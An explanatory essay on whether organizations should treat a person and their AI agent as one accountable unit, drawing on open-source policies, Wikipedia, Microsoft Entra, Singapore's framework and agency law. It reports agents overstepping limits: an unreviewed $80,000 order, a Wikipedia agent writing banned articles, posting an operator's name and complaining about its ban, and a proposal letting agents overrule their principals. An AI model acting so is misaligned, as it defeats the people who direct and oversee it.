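# Treating a human and their AI agent as one accountable unit in organizational governance

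## What does it mean to treat a person and their AI agent as one unit?

A human-agent pair is a person and the AI agent or agents acting for them, when an organization counts them as a single unit. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for someone. An organization whose members use AI agents has to decide whether each agent is a separate participant. If it treats each person and their agents as a pair, the agents don't count as additional members, debtors or voters.

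Developers make an AI agent by connecting a general-purpose AI model to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The user sets a goal, often in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it in repeated rounds of planning and tool use, with much less human help than earlier systems needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives online purchases as an example of a task people already delegate to agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent with access to a payment card can make a bad purchase itself, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one to its user.

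Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. OpenAI sells a rival called Dots, which can browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user opens to it. On December 2 the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Private shopping raises no question of membership, but the same people also belong to cooperatives, associations and companies, and they can use the same kind of software on the ordering systems and ballot pages there.

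The word "agent" had a legal meaning before it was applied to AI. A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. Under the American legal definition quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the principal must agree that the agent will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent must consent to do so. Software does not consent, so an AI agent is not a legal agent in this sense. The person it acts for is still its principal in the everyday sense, but that label alone does not determine what that person owes to others.

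### Ana's order

Ana belongs to a purchasing cooperative, through which small businesses buy supplies together. It has 100 members with one vote each. Ana leaves her ordering to an AI agent, and one night the agent places an order through the cooperative's system without her seeing it. The supplier, an outside firm, makes the goods, but nobody takes them, and the supplier loses $80,000.

The members call a meeting to decide whether to expel Ana, the AI agent, both, or neither. Ana could pay the supplier, or the company that made the AI agent could, or the cooperative could, at $800 a member. If none of them pays, the supplier bears the loss. The members also have to settle who votes on the matter. Ana might have to sit out the vote on her own case, or she might send the AI agent to cast her vote, or the AI agent might have a vote of its own.

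Each of these questions concerns a different purpose for which a person and their agent can be treated as one unit. Membership concerns whom the organization admits, suspends and expels. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Voting concerns whom the organization counts when it decides something. An organization can treat Ana and her AI agent as one for any of these purposes without doing so for the others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the general reason in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems and can therefore take apart again. They model this on property, where the law can let a person farm a field but forbid them to sell it. For AI agents they suggest combinations such as "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an agent can be sanctioned but cannot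 vote.

Ana's cooperative could treat each member and their AI agent as one unit for liability alone. It would pass a bylaw making members pay for whatever their agents order, but members would still vote in person by a show of hands, without AI agents. Or it could let each member's AI agent cast that member's single vote and leave the courts to decide who bears any losses. It could also admit each person and AI agent under one registration, suspend them together, and buy insurance to cover suppliers.

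When a person and their AI agents are treated as one unit, they share one vote. Suppose Ana belongs to an organization with 100 members. If every AI agent had its own vote, she could set up ten agents and control 11 of 110 votes. As one unit, she and her agents have one vote in 100, however many agents she runs, as long as she cannot register again under other names (called a Sybil attack in computer security).

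*Bit-politeia* (Yang, 2026) mixes these elements in a proposed online community that judges scientific work and rewards its authors in a virtual currency. Each person must authorize one AI agent as their exclusive proxy and can take part only through it. The AI agent discusses proposals, scores them and votes. When members break the rules, the community publicizes the breach and restricts or withdraws their right to take part. The pair is thus the unit of membership and voting, but not of liability, because neither penalty would return any money to a supplier like Ana's. The community also does not verify anyone's offline identity, so it cannot ensure that each person has only one vote.

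### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Accountability, liability and moral responsibility are different, though people often use "accountable", "liable" and "responsible" interchangeably. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In Ana's case the forum is the members' meeting. Liability is narrower, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, for example, one party pays for harm that another did because of the relationship between them. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whatever a court or a meeting decides.

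Small changes to the story can separate having to pay, having to explain and deserving blame. If an insurer covers the $80,000, Ana pays nothing, but she still has to explain herself to the other 99 members. If she had set a sensible spending limit and a software fault bypassed it, she might owe the money and deserve no blame. And if an engineer at the company that made the AI agent knew about the fault and released the product anyway, much of the blame belongs to someone the cooperative has no power to call to its meeting.

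AI agents meet only part of Bovens's definition. Ana's AI agent may hold the only record of how the order came about, but consequences do not affect it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, observes that the identities of AI agents are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. It concludes that each AI agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. This is probably the best reason for thinking of the person and the AI agent as a pair, because the software holds most of the explanation but only the person can face the consequences.

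The explanation may be of little use, however. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its teams over five months. One employee described telling the agent to stop responding so much; it agreed, but the employee had no idea where in its memory anything had changed. Members who questioned Ana's AI agent at a meeting could likewise get a fluent answer and be no better informed.

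### Two simpler rules

The cooperative could treat the AI agent as a tool rather than as half of a pair. Leibo and colleagues note that people hold the operator of a car or refrigerator responsible when the machine works as specified, and may hold the manufacturer responsible when it does not, as when a factory installs brakes badly. On this view, the cooperative counts only Ana as a member, her software has the same standing as her telephone, and no bylaw has to change.

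The rule assumes that the operator chose the act, but Ana set a goal and the software chose the particular order. An owner in her position may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision, and if that argument succeeds, the outsider bears the loss. It is also hard to tell whether an AI agent worked as specified when the specification was a sentence or two of plain English.

Qadri and colleagues observed this mismatch in a study of an AI agent that acted without waiting for commands. It left comments across shared documents that sent developers to check errors that were not there, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The researchers conclude that calling such software a tool ignores how much initiative it takes. But they think "teammate" is a risky word too, because workplace accountability relies on people who care about their reputation and can feel shame.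 The evidence comes only from interviews with 17 people at one company, about an agent whose developers had deliberately made it proactive, so it illustrates how the two labels fail without showing how often they do. Treating a human and an agent as a pair would not have worked here either, because a pair needs one identifiable person and this agent served whole teams. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people giving it orders.

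The opposite approach is to admit the AI agent as a separate member. Vela Network's *Governance* page describes such a plan for a small DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, whose rules and votes run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). AI agents sit beside humans in a chamber that handles technical changes, where voting power depends on stake and recent reputation. A Citizens' Council, open only to humans, gives one vote to each person who passes an identity check, and the council can veto in an emergency.

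Giving an AI agent its own seat does not settle how it would pay a claim against it. Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court might likewise seize an AI agent's operating funds. That works only if the agent has funds of its own, and Ana's agent can only spend Ana's money. Expelling the agent would not achieve much either, since Ana could start another copy the next morning. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, lists two questions as unsolved. One is who is liable when an AI agent that holds assets and votes causes harm, and the other is whether existing corporate forms can take AI members.

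Leibo and colleagues' case for sanctioning software directly is strongest when no owner can answer for it, for example when an AI agent earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. Treating the person and agent as one unit doesn't help there, because no person is left to hold accountable. This is less of a worry in a cooperative that admitted Ana by name and can cut off her AI agent's access when she leaves or dies, provided it has a rule for doing so.

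Ana's AI agent falls between these two pictures. It uses her permissions and follows her instructions, but it also makes its own decisions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes such an agent as "neither fully human nor fully machine for governance purposes". The agent may also start sub-agents, each with its own permissions and trail of actions. Treating Ana and her agent as a pair groups the agent and all its sub-agents under Ana.

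### What the pair would add

If the only effect of pairing Ana with her AI agent is that Ana is held responsible for what it does, the pairing is a new name for the old rule that the owner is responsible. Some organizations already record a sponsor, the person answerable for an AI agent's purpose and continued use, without treating the two as a pair. The idea is useful only if it changes something else, and it might do so in three ways: shared sanctions, a shared record and joint standing.

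With shared sanctions, a penalty for the conduct of either falls on both. If Ana were only responsible for her AI agent, she could pay the supplier, delete the agent, install another and remain a member in good standing. A shared suspension would stop her from buying through the cooperative, whether by hand or with a different AI agent. That is harsh if she could not have prevented the order, and it can also leave the underlying problem in place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that AI agents that run from a single specification can all carry the same flaw. If 40 other members use the same product as Ana, expelling her leaves 40 copies in use.

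Yang's community would keep a shared record, which is one history for the person and the software together. Participants regularly score each other's AI agents on reliability and expertise, and they also score the research of the people behind the agents. A high combined score makes election to the senior groups more likely. In Ana's cooperative, the $80,000 order would stay on the pair's record after she switched AI products, and years of careful ordering would count in her favor. The weakness is that a discarded agent's conduct may predict little about the next one's, though it does show something about how she supervises them.

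Joint standing goes furthest, because the pair holds the seat and neither member can use it alone. Yang's residents can take part only through their AI agents, which serve the progress of science first, the prosperity of the community second and the resident's own interests third. The agents can disregard a resident's opinion if it conflicts with these aims or seems irrational. An organization might welcome that as a check on self-interest. But an AI agent that can overrule its person no longer simply acts for them, and in Ana's cooperative it could vote to expel the pair against her wishes.

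A milder version would require two approvals for any large order, one from Ana and one from the software. The $80,000 order then could not have gone out while she slept. If she had approved it without reading it, she would have had to explain that to the meeting too.

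## Which organizations already tie each AI agent to an answerable person?

Several organizations have rules that tie automated software to a person who answers for it. The rules differ in whether the software gets its own account, who answers for it, what the penalties are and how many agents one person may bring. No organization appears to have adopted a charter that makes a person and their AI agent a single member, though Yang's proposed scientific community would come close.

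### Software projects that admit only the person

Open-source software projects faced the problem early because almost anyone can send them work. A contributor proposes a change to the code, and experienced members called maintainers review it before adding it. AI models have made proposals easy to write, but a maintainer still has to read each one.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for translating programming languages into processor instructions, adopted its rule in January 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review whatever an AI model produces before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always the author, is "fully accountable" for the work and should be able to answer questions about it. The rule covers code, design proposals, bug reports and comments, and it bans AI agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. In Ana's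 cooperative, a similar rule would have required her to read the $80,000 order before it went out.

LLVM adopted the rule because of the work involved in checking contributions. According to the message accompanying the change, LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, nuisance contributions had always existed, but the number written with AI help rose during 2025. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth. The rule thus mainly stops contributors from leaving the checking to others, and it does not address harm to outsiders such as Ana's supplier.

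Members debated the draft in a request for comments, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*. Its drafter had first asked contributors to "own" their contributions, then dropped this as too vague and asked them to review the work and be ready for questions, so that nobody would have to tell a reviewer, "I don't know, an LLM did it". Another participant pointed out that a contributor could forward the reviewer's questions to the AI model and post its answers, which would waste even more of the reviewer's time. The policy discourages this, but a reviewer who sees only the text may not be able to tell who wrote it.

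The members also disagreed about exceptions. One wanted a regular process for admitting AI agents that do narrow maintenance jobs, in which people would check every change during a trial period and a committee would then decide. Others replied that reviewers needed relief now and that the project could amend the policy when a useful agent came along. LLVM's project council has since approved one exception, for a bot that uses AI models to maintain some of the project's build files. The policy does not name a person who answers for the bot's changes.

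The penalties are mild. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the rule posts a standard reply asking for more justification, and can label the contribution so that other reviewers give it lower priority. If the contributor does not improve it, moderators lock the conversation. Nobody compensates the reviewers for their lost time. One participant in the *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* discussion pointed out that a company can dismiss an employee who misuses AI, whereas an open project deals with the general public.

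The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses a signature to make a person responsible for AI-generated code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review the generated code, check that it meets the license terms and take full responsibility for it. Under the same document, an agent used to find bugs should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, state what it could not test, and leave the result for the person to review, and it must never send anything itself.

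However, a signature does not prove that the signer read the code, and the kernel's developers have not promised to enforce the rule. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. Levin agreed to write the document but did not commit to enforcing it.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops standards for digital identity, reserves membership for "individual humans and organizational employers of humans" and does not let AI agents join or contribute independently. The question came up because an AI agent had been sending friendly, well-informed emails to its working groups. DIF objected that nobody could establish who held the rights to the agent's text, and that a standard that copied someone's protected work could be legally unsafe.

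This argument applies to human-agent pairs as well as to independent agents. DIF's technical committee had too little confidence to accept an agent's contributions even when the person who deploys it is clearly identified. Knowing whom to hold responsible does not remove the legal risk from the standard. DIF does let members use AI to help with translation, coding or drafting if a human submits the work and takes responsibility for its legal consequences.

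### Bots with accounts of their own

Wikipedia has long let bots edit under their own accounts. On the English edition, the operator creates the bot's account, and the bot policy requires its user page to prominently identify the operator's account. The operator needs approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers that typically asks for a short trial first. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage it does.

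Wikipedia treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator rather than as an additional editor. This is probably the existing rule closest to treating a human and their agent as one unit. The policy also ties the bot's status to its operator's. If an administrator loses their powers, any bot they run with administrator powers should lose them too, unless the person stepped down voluntarily and without controversy. Wikipedia withdraws a bot's approval for inactivity only after both the bot and its operator have been idle for two years.

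Administrators can block a Wikipedia bot that malfunctions or exceeds its approval, but this does not automatically penalize its operator. Operators may face sanctions in some cases, but the Bot Approvals Group has no authority over them, and complaints about them go through the ordinary dispute procedure. One person can also run several bots, and Wikipedia's bot policy suggests a separate account for each task as an option. Each task needs approval, and bots are usually limited to 20 edits a minute. Ana's cooperative could copy this by approving her AI agent to order certain supplies up to a certain price, which would have put the $80,000 order outside its approval.

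All of this depends on operators coming forward. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognized the text as AI-generated, and the account then disclosed that it was an AI agent built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch, and an editor blocked the account. The agent had stated on its user page that it took responsibility for the accuracy of its additions, but no one could hold it to that.

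Finding a person to hold responsible was also hard. When an editor asked the agent about its purpose, it posted the full name of its supposed operator, but Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities, and the name could have been false. Editors had already halted the agent once with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. A second attempt failed, and one editor then found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. Someone was apparently supervising the agent, but The Wikipedian had received no reply from the person believed to be its operator when it published the story. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent published several blog posts complaining about the ban.

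GitHub, the website where LLVM reviews its code, comes closest to a limit of one agent per person. Under GitHub's terms, in effect since April 27, 2026, a human must create every account. That person can also set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but must accept the terms on its behalf. The owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine account does, even if several people direct it. Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account.

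GitHub's limit covers only free accounts, and its terms do not stop an owner from running several AI agents through the same machine account. GitHub requires only a valid email address to register, not a real name, so someone with three addresses could pose as three people. An organization that gives each member a vote would need a much better check on who is registering if it used a rule like this.

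### The compulsory sponsor in Microsoft Entra

An employer already knows who its staff are, so it can record which person each AI agent is linked to in the system that controls who may sign in. Microsoft sells such a system, Entra, whose Agent ID feature gives each agent its own identity, permissions and activity log.

In Entra, its identity system, Microsoft distinguishes between an agent's owners, sponsors and managers. Owners handle technical matters such as settings and passwords. Sponsors answer for the agent's purpose, decide whether it is still needed and justify its access to the organization's systems. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy, and can request access for the agent but cannot change or delete it. Owners and managers are optional, but nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor. If an employee creates an agent through an application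 and names no sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor.

Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* explains that this requirement exists because, without a sponsor or owner, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates too many permissions or behaves oddly during a security incident. A sponsor can judge whether the behavior is expected and suspend the agent, but cannot change its settings or credentials. Sponsors may therefore have too little control to deserve the blame when something goes wrong.

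Microsoft allows an agent to have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. If a group of 30 colleagues sponsored an agent that made a bad purchase, each of them could reasonably assume that somebody else had been watching it. Microsoft's sponsorship rules set no maximum on how many agents one person can sponsor, so one employee could apparently sponsor hundreds.

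When a sponsor leaves the organization, Microsoft automatically transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. This is sensible for an employer, which may want to keep the agent working. But the manager may know little about the agent, and the agent's log stays with the agent's identity. A lasting pair of human and agent would instead end when the person left, and their shared record would follow the person.

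Entra's penalties apply to the software too, and the employer decides on any discipline for the sponsor. Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent, every agent created from the same template, or all agents in the organization. Disabling by template can stop every copy of a faulty agent at once, an advantage over suspending human-agent pairs. But Microsoft warns that disabling all agents can lead teams to run software under other kinds of identity that are harder to monitor.

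### Singapore's advice to organizations

The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and expanded it in May. The framework is advice for any organization that deploys AI agents. Under it, these organizations and the people who oversee the agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

The framework is not binding. IMDA presents it as a collection of emerging best practices and invites companies to suggest changes. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance, and *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls it a best-practice guide. An organization that ignores the framework may still face penalties under other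 laws, but not for departing from the framework.

IMDA recommends that each AI agent have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising AI agent. Of these, only a tie to a human user would give the members of Ana's cooperative a particular person to question. The framework's advice on permissions comes closer to treating a person and their agent as a pair. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organization should record what they delegate. If Ana could not place an $80,000 order, her AI agent could not place one for her. IMDA suggests a central register to keep the number of agents under control, but does not propose a maximum per person.

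IMDA asks for less human review than LLVM does. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every task once an organization uses agents on a large scale, and recommends human approval for important steps, such as irreversible actions. It also asks organizations to check whether these approvals are effective, since people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well before. Organizations can do this, for example, by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A member who approves every order within two seconds is probably not reading them, and monitoring could let the cooperative notice this before an expensive mistake.

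The automation company Dayos, one of the framework's case studies, divides the work by risk. Before introducing an AI agent to handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study shows that a company can run such a system, but IMDA includes no evidence on how many errors it prevented.

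In another case study, PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses AI agents to draft parts of its internal reports and divides responsibility for the agents among several teams. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers build and monitor the software. The owner's role resembles that of a sponsor in Entra. Few small businesses have separate teams for these jobs, so in Ana's cooperative most of the jobs would fall to Ana or the company that sold her the agent.

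### A motion to admit AI agents on their own

A 2026 motion put to Sneed DAO, a blockchain organization, would not have tied AI agents to an answerable person. In *Motion to Formally Recognize AI Agents as Participating Members of Sneed DAO*, Jmai, an AI agent built by Passion Planet, proposed that AI agents take part in governance "on equal footing with human members" if they hold staked neurons, which are DAO tokens that the holder locks up in return for voting rights. On March 8, Jmai became the first AI to register a name on the DAO's website, where it also posted on the forum, sent messages and tipped other users.

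It is unclear whether the motion passed. The vote may have mattered less than the title suggests, because Jmai had already used a staked neuron to vote on forum posts. The software evidently let an AI agent take part in at least some votes without a declaration of membership.

Voting rights come from locked tokens, so a person who divided their tokens among ten AI agents would not gain votes by doing so. The DAO therefore has less need to limit agents than Ana's cooperative, which counts members rather than tokens.

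The DAO still needs someone to answer for AI agents. The motion welcomes them as "good citizens" but does not require a sponsor or operator, and it sets no penalty for an agent that behaves badly. The DAO's decisions can involve money, since DefiLlama's list of its proposals from the summer of 2026 includes a treasury transfer, which voters defeated, as well as software upgrades. If AI agents helped to approve a harmful transfer, the motion would not oblige the people behind them to explain the votes or repay the loss.

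## What does the law of principals and agents say about such a pair?

An organization's internal rules may not name anyone who is accountable for an AI agent, so an outsider who loses money because of one has to rely on general law. The closest part is agency law, which covers people who act for other people. The easiest way to see how much of it applies to software is to first suppose that Ana's AI agent is a person.

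### If Ana had hired a buyer

Suppose Ana employs Ben to order her supplies, and Ben places the $80,000 order. American courts developed the rules for such cases over time. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes these rules in the Restatement, which courts often follow although it is not a statute. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main definitions.

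Ana has to pay for the order if Ben had authority to place it. He had actual authority if he reasonably believed, from what Ana had said or done, that she wanted him to place it. He might have had it if she told him to keep the shelves full and never mentioned a limit, but not if she told him never to spend more than $5,000.

Even then, the supplier may win through apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone can act for a principal and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Ben's own assurances don't count. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases. In 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals. The company had told him to promise payment only from each recital's revenue, but he promised to pay the singers regardless, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company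 to his promise. In a 2006 case, a man used an email address at a company's domain to buy old rail cars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The company had let him use its office and email but had given him no position. The court decided that an email address alone was not enough to make a seller believe he could buy rail cars on the company's behalf.

Ana's private $5,000 limit would therefore give her little protection if she had made Ben her buyer and people in that job often place large orders. She would have a better argument if her business had never spent more than $2,000 at a time and the supplier knew it. Apparent authority can also continue after the job ends. If Ana dismisses Ben on Monday and tells nobody, a supplier may still be able to rely on an order he places on Tuesday.

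The supplier might make the same argument against the cooperative, because the order came through its system. The result would depend on what the cooperative had led suppliers to believe. Invoices in the cooperative's name would strengthen the supplier's argument, and a clear notice that members buy on their own account would weaken it.

A different rule applies to harm outside a contract. Suppose Ben is collecting supplies in Ana's van and carelessly hits a pedestrian. Ana is vicariously liable if Ben is her employee and was acting within the scope of his employment, even if she hired and trained him carefully. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under the Restatement, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. Ana would usually not be vicariously liable if Ben were an independent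 contractor.

An employer is not vicariously liable for what an employee does on their own business. The Restatement excludes an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers often call this a frolic. If Ben had borrowed the van for a day at the beach, the pedestrian would have a claim against Ben but no vicarious claim against Ana.

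Ben is liable for his own careless driving in either case. When Ana is liable too, the pedestrian can sue either or both of them and collect the whole award from whichever can pay (joint and several liability). With a contract, if Ben had authority, the bargain is between Ana and the supplier, and he ordinarily owes the supplier nothing. If he had neither kind of authority, the supplier can generally claim from him.

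Ana may also have a claim against Ben. A legal agent has a duty to stay within their actual authority, to follow lawful instructions and to be loyal to the principal. If Ben ignored the $5,000 limit and Ana had to pay the supplier anyway, she could try to recover her loss from him.

The law thus treats Ana and Ben as one party when an outsider makes a claim, but as two when they settle claims between themselves. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, found vicarious liability hard to explain and suspected in 1891 that it rested on a fiction in which master and servant are "feigned to be all one person". Treating a human and their AI agent as one unit revives something like this fiction, but the human has no second person to settle claims with.

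### Replacing the buyer with software

An AI agent is not a legal agent, both because software cannot consent and because the Restatement requires principals and agents to be persons who can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and a tool of its user.

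On this view, the $80,000 order is Ana's order. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. Proving that she was asleep therefore doesn't help Ana. The separate rules on mistakes in contracts may help her, for example if the supplier should have noticed that the order was forty times her usual size.

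She also loses the defense that an employer has when an employee was on a frolic, meaning off on their own business. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like such an employee, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. This seems right, since the test for a frolic depends on what the employee intended, and here there is no employee whose intentions a court could examine.

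However, the comparison with a fax machine can also help Ana, because the instrument rule is strict about orders but fairly lenient about accidents. The user of a tool is usually liable for accidents only if they were careless, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even when the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose Ana's AI agent emails the other members a false warning that a rival supplier's ladders collapse. The rival might have to show that Ana herself did something wrong. If Ben had sent the email as part of his job, Ana could be liable however well she had supervised him.

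DeMott wrote this about twenty years ago, when a typical electronic agent made purchases within limits set by a programmer. An AI agent can take steps that nobody listed in advance. But the Restatement excludes software because it has no legal personality, so a more capable AI agent is still an instrument unless a court or legislature changes its status.

Several other parts of agency law can't be applied when the agent is software. The supplier can't collect from the AI agent, and Ana can't recover her loss from it. She may have a claim against the company that sold it to her, depending on their contract and on product law. A legal agent must not take benefits from outsiders for work on the principal's behalf, or secretly act for the other side. Software owes no such duty, so if its vendor took commissions from suppliers, Ana would have to find a rule that bound the vendor.

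An AI agent may also go on placing orders after its principal has died or withdrawn its authority, until someone disables it or cancels its access. A human agent loses actual authority on learning of either event, and an honest one then stops.

A human agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. When an AI agent calls on AI agents run by other companies, no person in between has that responsibility. Srinivasan (2026) points out that a company may not know which other agents acted on its behalf, and argues that the chain of authorization then breaks. Treating Ana and her agents as a pair would restore the chain, but she might then be responsible for software she has never heard of.

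### Blaming the AI

The best-known attempt to separate a company from its software came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

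Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a paraphrase that news reports later misattributed to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

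The tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent, rather than vicariously liable for the chatbot as it would be for an employee. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer because customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The decision is therefore weak support for the idea that owners are always liable for what their AI does, since an owner who had tested the software thoroughly might have won.

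Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business and rejected Google's defense that users can check for themselves. Both cases concern companies that published wrong information, and neither involves an AI agent that spent its user's money.

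The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute changes less than this might suggest. While the bill was pending, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that no defendant was known to have won with the argument, and gave only Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. It added that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups feared that the bill would exclude evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault, but the final text expressly allows all three.

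If someone sued Ana in California over her AI agent's false warning about ladders, she could not argue in her defense that the agent acted on its own. She could still argue that no reasonable owner would have foreseen the email, or that the company that made the software was more to blame. In practice, the barred defense may be hard to tell apart from the argument about foreseeability, because a defendant can reword "the AI did it by itself" as "nobody could have known that it would". Courts will have to decide how far to accept the reworded defense.

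Srinivasan objects that when the systems of three companies interact, the statute does not specify which company loses the defense. Its wording suggests that every company that developed, modified or used the AI loses the defense. But a plaintiff would still have to show whose AI caused the harm, and the statute does not determine how the companies would share the cost.

### How careful the owner has to be

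Denying owners an excuse does not settle how careful they must be. Ayres and Balkin start from the problem that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Software has no human-like intentions, so people might escape liability by letting it do what they could not do themselves without legal risk.

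Ayres and Balkin would solve this with objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would expect the people behind it to take reasonable care. They argue that tests based on state of mind exist mainly to protect human freedom, because people who fear lawsuits may avoid saying or doing valuable things. Programs do not have this fear, but their users might, so Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary defamation rules for people who publish what an AI model has written. They would also add a duty to take reasonable steps to check it.

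They describe three ways a person can become liable. A principal is liable for what an agent does on their behalf, so Ana could be liable for the order. People can also be liable for poor training, design or supervision, which could apply to the software company if it built the agent badly, and to Ana if she gave the agent her password without setting a spending limit. Whoever hosts a program for others to use can be liable for foreseeable harm, which could apply to an organization that offered AI agents to its members.

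Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. An employer's own care is no defense when an employee does harm at work, so the principle, taken literally, would make the employer as liable for the software's email as for Ben's. But much of their article is about reasonableness, a standard under which a careful employer would still be liable for Ben's email but not the software's. They list negligence, strict liability and the highest standard of care as possible rules for different situations.

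The choice between negligence and vicarious liability will matter more as AI agents improve. Ayres and Balkin accept that if false statements by AI models become rare enough, users may reasonably rely on what the models produce. Suppose an AI agent sends one harmful message in 100,000. Ana is hardly careless to trust it, so the injured party bears the loss under negligence, while Ana bears it under vicarious liability. A cooperative that wants to protect outsiders from rare failures would therefore have to promise payment regardless of fault, because members can take reasonable care and such failures will still happen.

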